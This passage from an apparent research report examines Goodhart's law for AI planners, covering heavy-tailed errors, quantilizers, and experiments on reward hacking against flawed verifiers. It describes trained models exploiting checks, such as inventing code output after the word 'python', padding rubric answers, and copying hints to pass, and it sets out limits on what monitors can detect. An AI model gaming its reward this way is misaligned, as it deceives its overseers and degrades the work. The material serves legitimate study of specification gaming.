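$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid T=t] = \rho\,\frac{s_V}{s_T}\,t$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between V and T, $s_V$ and $s_T$ are their spreads, and the average plan scores zero on both. A plan twice as far above average on T is expected to be twice as far above average on V. Selecting on T improves V less than selecting on V directly would, but stricter selection on T always raises V on average.

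So does checking. Take 100 plans with the correlation (0.6) and single-check reliability (0.5) used earlier. The highest of 100 independent bell-curve scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. Multiplying that figure by the correlation between U and V gives the average V of the planner's choice:

| What the planner knows | Correlation of U with V | Average V of the chosen plan (standard deviations above the mean) |
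|---|---|---|
| One check per plan | 0.42 | 1.06 |
| Four checks per plan | 0.54 | 1.35 |
| T exactly | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| V exactly | 1.00 | 2.51 |

Every extra check improves the outcome in this case, although it leaves a large misspecification in place. If T is V plus an independent error, the T of the plan chosen with exact knowledge exceeds its V by about 2.7 standard deviations of V. Anyone who read the planner's forecast as a forecast of V would be badly disappointed, but the checking would still have been worth doing.

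### Light and heavy tails

That result depends largely on the bell curve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats T as the sum of V and an independent error, and shows that the outcome of strong selection depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A bell curve is light-tailed, which means that extreme values become rare very quickly. Of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. If errors follow a bell curve, a very high T is therefore much more likely to come from a fairly large error combined with a fairly high V than from a huge error alone.

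In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are not much rarer than large ones. If the chance of an error above $x$ falls in proportion to $1/x^3$, one in eight of the errors above 100 is above 200, and the same fraction of those above 1,000 is above 2,000. A very high T then tends to come almost entirely from whichever of V and the error has the heavier tail.

The post states two results for the limit of very strong selection. If the error's upper tail is lighter than an exponential curve and V has no upper bound, the average V of the selected plans grows indefinitely. If the error is heavy-tailed and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average V falls to that of a plan picked at random, because selection only finds larger errors.

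Independent errors can't push the average V any lower. For an error of any fixed size, requiring a high T amounts to requiring a high V, which can only raise the average V. Because the error carries no information about V, the same is true when errors of different sizes are mixed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by examining the correlation between T and V among only the top-scoring plans. When V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution, selecting harder beyond a certain point doesn't change the average V. When V and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation fades, but extremely slowly. When V is evenly spread and the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the correlation turns negative, so the average V peaks and then drops as selection gets stronger.

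By their rule of thumb for power-law errors, selecting less than the top 49% of plans by T can be counterproductive if T and V have a correlation of 0.9 over all plans. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1%, as a planner does when it picks the best of 100 plans, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These limits concern how hard the planner selects on T, and a planner can't meet them just by checking less. If one plan has an error of 40 points and the checks have noise of 4, a single check per plan will usually rank that plan first. Further checks mainly help rank the sound plans, which the planner isn't choosing.

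### Whether loopholes are independent of value

Independence would mean that a plan's unearned points are unrelated to how good the plan is. Suppose each of 100 plans has a 1% chance of gaining 10 extra points on T by luck, whatever its V, and that V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A planner that calculates T exactly picks one of the lucky plans 63% of the time. The average V of its choice is 1.1, compared with 2.5 if no plan had extra points and 0 for a random pick. The loopholes remove over half of the benefit of checking, but checking is still better than picking at random.

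The ambulance queue is different because it raises the score without getting anyone treated sooner, and staff who spend time managing the recorded wait have less time to treat patients.

A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that makes this connection explicit. The model assumes that people value several features of the world, that more of each is better, and that raising any of them uses up a limited budget. If the objective leaves some features out, strong optimization sacrifices them to increase the rest. The commenter finds this unsurprising, because the assumptions rule out improvements that use none of the budget, such as a more efficient design. Real hospitals can make such improvements, and a planner that finds one can raise T and V together. The model fits better once those improvements have run out, which matches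 the timing of the gaming in New Zealand.

According to the post itself, V and the error are probably not independent. Ambitious plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to evaluate, so both V and the error vary more among them. The relation is more favourable in some fields. A formal proof, for example, can be a very good answer and easy to check.

An objective whose errors average zero still offers no protection once the independence is gone. Suppose there are 98 ordinary plans with T = V = 1 and two drastic plans with V = −10. The objective overrates one drastic plan by 20 points and underrates the other by 20, giving them T = 10 and T = −30. The errors average zero among the drastic plans and are all zero among the ordinary ones. A plan picked at random has an average V of 0.78, but a planner that knows T exactly always picks the overrated drastic plan, whose V is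 −10.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of V, but a heavier tail at some levels than at others. As selection on T gets stronger, the average V falls without limit. So a designer who has measured the error's average and typical size, and found both acceptable, still doesn't know whether strong selection is safe.

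A better guide is how plans can raise the score. If a plan can score well only by doing the work people want done, the bell-curve picture may be close enough, and more checking is a sensible use of computing time. But there is no good reason to assume independence if some plan can raise the score without doing that work.

### When the planner never thought of a loophole

One version of the bounded-search argument still holds. A planner with little computing power may never generate the ambulance queue plan, and checking can only select from the plans it generated. If all of those are sound, more checking picks the one with the highest T, which won't be a bad plan, though it may not be the best by V.

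A short list of candidate plans is only as safe as the process that produced it. If each candidate has a 1% chance of being a loophole plan, a list of five contains at least one about 5% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, a list of five contains at least one 83% of the time, compared with 63% for a list of a hundred at the 1% rate.

A planner might have a source like the second one because the source has already selected for high T. A program that learned to write plans by studying hospitals that met the four-hour target would have learned from some that gamed it. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) describes simulated creatures that researchers evolved to walk fast, but that gained speed by growing large legs and falling over. Each round of evolution keeps the variants that score well, so the final candidates come from a long search for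 high T. Even if a planner compares only the last three designs, all three may be built to fall over.

Limiting the search for plans but not the checking is a reasonable policy when the candidates were produced independently of the score, such as a file of plans that doctors wrote before the target existed. It is much less reasonable when the plan generator was itself optimized for the same objective.

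### Noise as a restraint, and quantilizers

Since noise kept the planner away from the loophole plan in the 101-plan example, someone might conclude that designers should keep it.

Noise is an unreliable restraint, though, because its effect depends on the size of the loophole's lead. The loophole plan in that example was only one point ahead, but with a lead of 40 points and the same noise, the planner would pick it almost every time after a single check. Noise also hides the small differences between sound plans before it hides a large lead, so adding enough to hide a big loophole's lead would remove nearly all the useful information from the scores. Noise can also make the planner choose plans that are bad even by T, such as the fifty plainly bad ones in the longer version of that example.

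Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a controlled alternative called a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. The designer starts with a distribution of actions that is reasonably safe to draw from, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. The program ranks the actions by estimated score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and draws an action at random from it. With $q = 0.1$, it draws from the best-scoring tenth. With $q = 1$, it imitates the distribution, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to the actions that the distribution contains.

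Cutting the distribution down to a fraction $q$ of its weight multiplies the chance of any remaining action by $1/q$ at most. Write $D(a)$ for the chance of action $a$ in the trusted distribution, $Q(a)$ for its chance under the quantilizer, and $h(a)$ for the harm that the action does, which is zero or more. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h]$$

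A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times.

Suppose hospital managers propose the ambulance queue once in every thousand plans, that it does 10 units of harm, that their other plans do none, and that the queue has the highest T of all. (The numbers are invented.)

| Fraction kept | Chance of choosing the queue | Expected harm |
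|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the managers) | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10 |

The derivation doesn't depend on how accurate the scores are. Even if the planner knows T exactly, its chance of choosing the queue at $q = 0.1$ is still at most 1%. Extra checking then helps the planner sort the better-scoring plans from the worse, while $q$ limits the damage from the loophole. On the list with a hundred sound plans, fifty plainly bad ones and one loophole plan, a planner that knows T exactly and draws uniformly at random from the top half gets an average V of 0.85. The maximizer's best average on that list, among the three levels of checking tried earlier, was −0.1.

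*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) combines the two steps. It considers an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each, where a small number of states show a false reward. The agent picks a state at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. When at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent's long-run average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about 0.06. The same guarantee holds when the rewards are also noisy, provided the agent first revisits every state until it has a close estimate of its expected reward.

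That figure is easy to reconstruct if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best threshold is then about 0.97, which roughly 3.2% of states reach. At most 0.1% of all states are corrupt, so a random pick from the top 3.2% is corrupt at most about once in 32 tries, and otherwise earns at least 0.97.

The cap that protects against harmful plans also limits excellent ones. If the managers would think of an excellent plan once in a million tries, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose it at most once in a hundred thousand. The risk of harm also accumulates, so a 1% chance of choosing the queue on each decision becomes a 63% chance of choosing it at least once in a hundred independent decisions. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that the results depend strongly on how the designer specifies the distribution.

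Carey sets out when the guarantee holds. Treat the harm as the amount by which T overstates V, and let $k$ be its average over the trusted distribution. If V never exceeds T, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[T] - \frac{k}{q}$$

A version of this guarantee still holds if V can exceed T by up to a fixed amount, but not if it can do so without limit. In that case, hidden benefits in some actions could cancel hidden harms in others, so the average over the distribution would look fine even though the top tenth might contain only the harms. There is also no guarantee for a program that gives any weight to actions outside the distribution. Within the distribution, when V can't exceed T by more than a fixed amount and the designer knows only that the average overstatement is at most $k$, no other strategy has a better worst case.

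Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately poor objective. In one, a car had to cross a hill, but the objective rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the objective rewarded leaning. The third was a pinball game in which players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing, including 380 recordings for pinball and 3,835 for the hopping robot.

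The quantilizers beat the programs trained to maximize the objective on all three tasks, because those programs exploited the objective's flaws. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of recordings also clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for the pinball task, and only for an exact quantilizer, while these programs approximated one from a limited set of recordings. The experiments support holding back from full maximization more clearly than they support quantilizing in particular.

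### Agents that care about the outcome

So far, this report has assumed a planner designed to seek a high score. Some alignment researchers object that this design is itself bad, and that an agent with sensible motives would have no reason to choose a plan that exploits a loophole.

Their argument depends on the difference between using an evaluation and trying to get a high one. For example, one hospital manager might want the recorded four-hour share to be as high as possible, while another wants patients treated sooner and uses the recorded share as evidence of whether that is happening. Both compare plans and look at the figures. When they work out that the ambulance queue only delays the start of the clock, the first manager still wants the plan because it raises the recorded share, and the second drops it because patients won't be treated any sooner.

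The second manager can also predict that a long search for odd plans that look wonderful on paper would probably end in her fooling herself. She doesn't want that, so she spends the time on something else. On this view, her concern for patients doesn't need a flawless definition either. She may overlook some patients or care too much about others and still run a decent department, because she isn't searching for the cases where her judgment fails.

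The first manager's stated objective, T, is the recorded share, while the second manager's T is prompt treatment and the recorded share is one input to U. In terms of the three errors, the queue's unearned points are an estimator bias for the second manager, and better checking removes it. The objection therefore leaves the argument about checking intact, because the argument's fourth premise doesn't apply to a manager whose T gives the queue a bad score.

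Critics reply that designers would still have to produce the second manager, and that her values could come out wrong too. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to the trainers. If they reward plans that improve the records because they believe patients are being treated sooner, the agent may come to value good records. It could then choose the queue without deceiving itself, because it would see the queue as a clever way to get what it wants. Taking care not to fool itself protects the agent's own standard, whether or not that standard matches V.

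Borderline cases create another difficulty. An agent that values prompt treatment has to decide whether a two-minute conversation with a nurse at the door counts as treatment. If counting it would let the agent treat thousands more patients "promptly", the agent will keep arriving at borderline cases like this as it searches for efficient plans, even though it never set out to exploit them.

Defenders of the outcome-valuing design answer that errors in an evaluator do more damage than errors in an agent's values. They argue that an agent that aims for high evaluations needs an evaluator that is right about every plan the agent can think of, because one wildly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result. In their view, slightly skewed values lead only to slightly skewed choices. The critics say that the evaluator needs to be right only about the plans the agent can actually find, and that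 an agent's values can also be badly skewed, as when it values good records and nothing else.

Each side relies mostly on thought experiments, which can't show how large either gap would be in a trained system. Both could accept the more limited point that extra checks help the manager who wants patients treated sooner only if some of them use information from outside the record, such as the time when a doctor first sees each patient. If she only ever looks at the recorded share, she will choose the queue as well.

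## Experiments that separate random error from systematic error

Researchers can measure how much harm a flawed evaluator does by building one with known flaws. Most such experiments use reinforcement learning from a verifier, in which a language model writes several answers to each question and a verifier scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above their question's average more likely. The verifier's score is U in these experiments, and it can differ from V because of any of the three errors.

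### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add errors they chose to the verifier and still know how many answers were right. Some errors were random, with the verifier accepting wrong answers, or rejecting right ones, with a fixed probability. Others were systematic, such as accepting every answer that contained the word "python".

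A short calculation explains why random errors should do less harm. Suppose the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability $a$ and rejects right ones with probability $b$. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so being right is worth

$$(1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

If a verifier randomly accepts half of all wrong answers and accepts every right one, a right answer still earns half a point more than a wrong one on average. The training signal is weaker but has the same direction, and the noise averages out over many answers. Gupta and Joshi find the same factor in several analyses of noisy rewards. But if the verifier accepts every answer containing the word "python", a wrong answer with that word earns as much as a right one, and repeating the check doesn't change this.

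Before training, the two models got about 21% and 16% of the sums right. Afterwards their accuracy depended on the kind of error:

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
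| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that moderate random noise delays learning but doesn't much change final performance. This fits the results for Qwen better than those for OLMo, which finished more than 13 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, one model reached 72% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% with no flips, but another collapsed when they flipped 30%.

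Systematic rejections usually did little damage, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo learned to use repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language, and both then improved at arithmetic.

Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When any answer containing "Certainly" got full marks, the model began its answers with the word and then did most of the sums correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly all got full marks and almost none scored above average, so learning stalled. When the word was "python", the model began writing something that looked like code and making up the result of running it. For the sum above, one answer gave −33.054, when the correct total is 79.637. Training kept reinforcing such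 answers because they always got full marks.

The researchers planted these triggers, but ordinary verifiers have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to accept stock openings to a chain of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

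A cautious designer might measure how often a verifier is wrong and use it only if the rate is low. Egashira and colleagues tested this idea with about sixty three-word phrases, training a separate model for each and accepting any answer that contained the phrase. For each phrase $t$ they also calculated what they call its conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

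Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the phrase before training, and $A^*(y)$ measures how much better answer $y$ did than the average answer to its question, according to the exact verifier. A positive $C(t)$ means that the phrase tends to appear in right answers. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
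|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases are part of correct working, so the model kept doing sums properly while the verifier stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and it disappeared from the model's answers before it could do harm. The verifier that accepted "add the first" did more damage than the one that accepted "let me verify", even though it wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start.

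In another test, the researchers took the verifier that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer and made it accept them on one side only. It then made strictly fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. Accepting near misses on only one side probably pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating.

The broad pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters. It also depended on what the model already tended to write. An instruction-trained version of Qwen never produced the word "python", so that loophole had no effect on it. Some loopholes do little harm even when a model uses them. In one case Gupta and Joshi report, leaky software tests inflated the training reward while accuracy on new problems barely changed.

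When the verifier accepted the loophole word "python" only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model didn't exploit the word at all. But the lower acceptance rate made the loophole less rewarding as well as less predictable. At 50%, a wrong "python" answer earned half a point on average, while a right answer earned a full one, so these results don't show that noise itself protects against loopholes.

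Using the exact verifier once every ten steps mostly repaired the plateaus but only slowed the "python" collapse. Using it every second step prevented the collapse. The models usually kept the trigger words and combined them with correct working.

If T is a correct answer, all the planted acceptances are estimator bias, which a better verifier would remove. The experiments do not show what happens when the verifier accurately applies faulty instructions.

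### A better check of the same rubric

Both faults occur in a study of medical and scientific questions, the closest of these experiments to checking more carefully against the same objective. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that each came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as naming at least three symptoms. A verifier decided which criteria each answer met. In each subject, they did one training run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same, including the rubrics.

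Here, T is the score an answer would get if the verifier applied its rubric correctly. Changing the verifier changes the errors relative to T, but not T itself.

To estimate those errors, the researchers had a panel of three more advanced models mark the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the weighted share of the training verifier's newly credited criteria that all three models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both. For example, both gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion.

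The researchers then asked whether answers that did well on the rubric were actually better. In the medical run with the strong verifier, three models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the model from before training on 78.4%.

The ratings given without the rubric help explain the reversal. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The longer answers contained more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

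The rubrics favored this way of writing. 90.2% of their total weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the weights and these changes as a correlation, because they didn't retrain the model with different weights.

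A long, padded answer is therefore a small example of a loophole plan. It scores well when a verifier applies the rubric correctly, so making the verifier more accurate should not lower its score.

Even so, better verification produced better answers:

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overall quality, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |
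| Growth in answer length, medicine | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Growth in answer length, science | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

(The quality ratings come from judges without the rubric. The average across all three judges puts the decline in the strong medical run at 1.02, slightly more than in this comparison.)

The strong verifier reduced the decline by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science, but in both subjects the judges still preferred the model from before training. These results support the modest claim that better checking leaves the misspecification in place, but contradict the strongest claim, that better checking makes outcomes worse.

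The answer lengths also count against the middle claim, that better checking favours the loophole. If better checking had pushed the model towards padding, the model should have written longer answers with the strong verifier, but it wrote shorter ones. The weak verifier's own mistakes may also have rewarded padding, which would confound the comparison. On the earlier list with fifty plainly bad plans, better checking also improved the average outcome at first, before the loophole plan came to dominate and outcomes got worse. Two verifiers are too few to show whether outcomes would likewise get worse with a still better one.

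The judges without a rubric were instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This is sensible for medical advice, but it partly builds the preference for shorter answers into the quality ratings. The panel may also be wrong about some criteria. On a separate set of answers, the strong verifier agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the errors attributed to the verifier could be the panel's. The researchers also trained each configuration only once.

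The results look better on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics that doctors wrote. The run with the strong verifier raised the model's score from 0.21 to 0.32, while the run with the weak one peaked at 0.29 and fell back to 0.28. But HealthBench also gives about three quarters of its weight to whether answers include certain things, and judges without a rubric rated the trained model's answers to HealthBench questions slightly lower overall than the original model's.

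Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning sign that needs no outside panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric unprompted. The measure closely followed the panel's scores and showed when training with the weak verifier had stopped helping. With the strong verifier, it kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The measure tracks only progress on the rubric, so it can't be used to detect that the rubric is wrong.

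### Errors that change the ranking

A biased score can also be harmless. If a planner overrates every plan by five points, it still picks the same one.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied which biases matter with a task whose score can be computed exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks requests from an AI agent, such as sending an email, based on ten features, including the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can try them all to find which features determined each decision. A language model has to explain the decisions, and it gets a high exact score if it cites the features that mattered and leaves out the rest.

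The researchers then degraded this exact reward in seven ways and trained a model on each version. One version, the sufficiency proxy, measures only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. The model learned to pass this test by citing nearly every feature. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. By the end of training, the model scored 0.940 on the proxy, but its score on the exact reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

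Before training, the researchers had also audited each version of the reward. They wrote explanations with known exact scores and measured how often the degraded reward preferred the worse of two, counting a tie as half. They called this the selection error. In the table, which uses a second audit on the kind of rules used in training, two scores in one cell come from two runs:

| Reward used in training | Selection error | Exact score after training |
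|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards relevant features, ignores padding | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the stated decision is right | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | 0.641 |
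| Treats some related features as the same | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a language model read the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The reward with a missing rule ended up scoring explanations more than 0.3 too low, but it mostly ranked them correctly and did no clear harm. The reward that checked only the decision was harmful because almost every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

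Random misreading did about as much damage as the sufficiency proxy once the rate reached 15%, which complicates the idea that random errors only delay learning. A 15% rate is high when there are ten features, because the chance of at least one misreading is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%. The misreadings also lowered the scores on average, so the error was not purely random. In an earlier training setup with no limit on update size, the same 15% rate made the exact score collapse to 0.083 on a small test.

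Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the damage, measured as the exact score lost relative to training on the exact reward:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the reward gave different scores to different explanations. The multiplier $\beta$ was 1.81 for rewards that scored explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. An overgenerous reward can reinforce a bad habit, whereas a harsh one mostly fails to reward good answers. In one case, the audit was also more accurate than the researchers' intuition. It found that the language model judge ranked explanations fairly well, although the researchers had expected the model to exploit the judge because it initially scored explanations too high. The model trained with this judge ended up performing as well as those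 trained on the exact reward.

The researchers fitted the formula after the original runs had finished, and its numbers did not hold when they repeated the experiment with different software. The damage from the sufficiency proxy was 0.218 in the original runs but only between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten new ones. It was positive in all ten and more than two standard errors from zero in seven. The two multipliers fell to about 0.57 and 0.18, although the one for overgenerous rewards was still larger. The team tested several explanations for the smaller damage, including how many of the model's parameters training could change and the numerical precision of the calculations, and none accounted for it. Of the predictions they could score, nine held, six failed and one held only within the noise. Designers can therefore use the audit to sort rewards into safer and riskier ones, but they can't yet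 use it to predict how much damage to expect.

The audit also needs an exact reward to compare against, and an exact reward can itself be a poor objective. The researchers tested their models on real access rules from public software projects. The model trained on the sufficiency proxy still cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest average exact score, 0.779. The differences between the models' averages were too small to be reliable, but the exact score did not reveal a fault that was obvious from the number of features cited.

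### More candidates for a robot

The fourth experiment uses selection from a list, with no training between choices, as in the worked examples. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm choose its next movements by best-of-N selection, which means generating N candidates and keeping the one an evaluator scores highest. A second simulation predicted what each candidate would do and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers put errors only into these predictions. In one condition they added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, and in two others they made the arm in the second simulation respond too weakly or too strongly.

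The robot attempted 60 tasks ten times each, with 1 to 75 candidates per choice. An attempt counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

| Tasks and predictions | Candidates | Safe completions | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, perfect predictions | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All tasks, flawed predictions | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
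| Human-safety tasks at level L2, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda can, random position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm not responsive enough | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Over all the tasks, more candidates helped even when the predictions were flawed. With flawed predictions, they increased safe completions about half as much as they did with perfect predictions, and reduced violations about a fifth as much.

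The last three rows show the opposite trend, but Khattar and colleagues chose them after seeing the results, and the comparisons in those rows start from 5 or 30 candidates instead of 1. The soda and banana figures come from ten attempts at each setting, so the fall from 50% to 10% means one success instead of five. The human-safety result is better supported, because safe completions still fell from 77% to 64% when the researchers increased the attempts per task to 18. A similar reversal on obstacle-avoidance tasks weakened with the extra attempts.

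To find out why violations occurred, the team separated two kinds of unsafe choice. In a missed violation, the evaluator wrongly predicts that the action is safe. In an accepted violation, it predicts the violation but picks the action anyway, because the points for progress outweigh the penalty. Better prediction removes missed violations, but accepted violations can persist even with perfect predictions because they come from the weights in the objective.

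Missed violations became more common as the list of candidates grew. With random position errors, the team reused saved lists of 75 candidates and chose from the first 5, then the first 10, and so on, discarding candidates that looked unsafe. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of the rise may be because they counted more decisions when the list was longer. With 5 candidates, they left out 268 decisions because no candidate looked safe, and with 75 they left out none.

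The researchers tried drawing a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. This approach is similar to a quantilizer. With 75 candidates and predictions that made the arm too unresponsive, the best setting raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0%. With 600 attempts per setting, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

### How a planner with a fixed list differs

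None of the four designs keeps a list of candidates fixed and increases only the checking of each one. The robot experiment lengthens the list. The other three change the model that writes the answers, so a loophole that scores well early in training appears more often later.

That difference can produce failures that the argument about a fixed list doesn't predict. In the arithmetic experiment, a wrong answer containing "python" received the same reward as a right one, so extra checking of a fixed list would not favour it. Training collapsed anyway, because the model could produce such answers more easily than correct ones.

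The rubric experiment improves the checking without changing the objective, but each verifier shaped a different set of answers. A closer test would use the same set of answers throughout, including some padded ones, and have a verifier pick the best after reading each answer once, then after reading each ten times or reasoning more about each. Judges without the rubric would then rate the verifier's choices.

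The robot data would allow a similar test. An evaluator with random position errors could predict each of the 75 saved candidates many times and average the results. If the argument is right, the missed violations should become rarer as more predictions are averaged, while the accepted violations should remain.

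## Whether a planner can find the fault in its own objective

A person who saw the accepted violations persist might start to doubt the robot's objective. A planner could do the same only if it had information that revealed the fault and a reason to look for it.

### What the scores can reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove limits on what anyone can learn about a verifier's mistakes from its labels. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training used in the arithmetic experiments.) They consider a monitor that checks training for signs that the model is exploiting the verifier. The monitor has access to every question, answer and label, the model's parameters, and the probability of each answer.

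Suppose the verifier accepts two answers to a question, A and B. The labels are compatible with several different truths:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's label | Accepted | Accepted |
| Case 1 | Right | Right |
| Case 2 | Right | Wrong |
| Case 3 | Wrong | Right |

Training leaves the same record in all three cases because nothing in the process depends on which answers are really right. All three start from the same model. With the same random draws, the model writes the same answer, the verifier gives it the same label, and the update is the same, so the three cases also start the next step with identical models.

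A monitor that raises an alarm in case 2 must therefore also raise it in case 1, where nothing is wrong, so its chance of detecting wrong answers equals its chance of raising a false alarm.

Telling the monitor that one of the answers is wrong doesn't help it work out which. If it picks B, it is right in case 2 and wrong in case 3. If it guesses at random, its chances of error in those two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case its chance of error is 50% or more.

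The last limit applies to a program that adjusts the training to make wrong answers rarer without making right ones rarer. In case 2 it has to make B rarer without making A rarer, and in case 3 it has to do the reverse. The program gets the same record in both cases and makes the same adjustment, so it can't guarantee success in both.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts passed, but only 2.2% were right. The training record would have been the same if the task had been to get only the last two digits right, and the model would then have been almost perfect.

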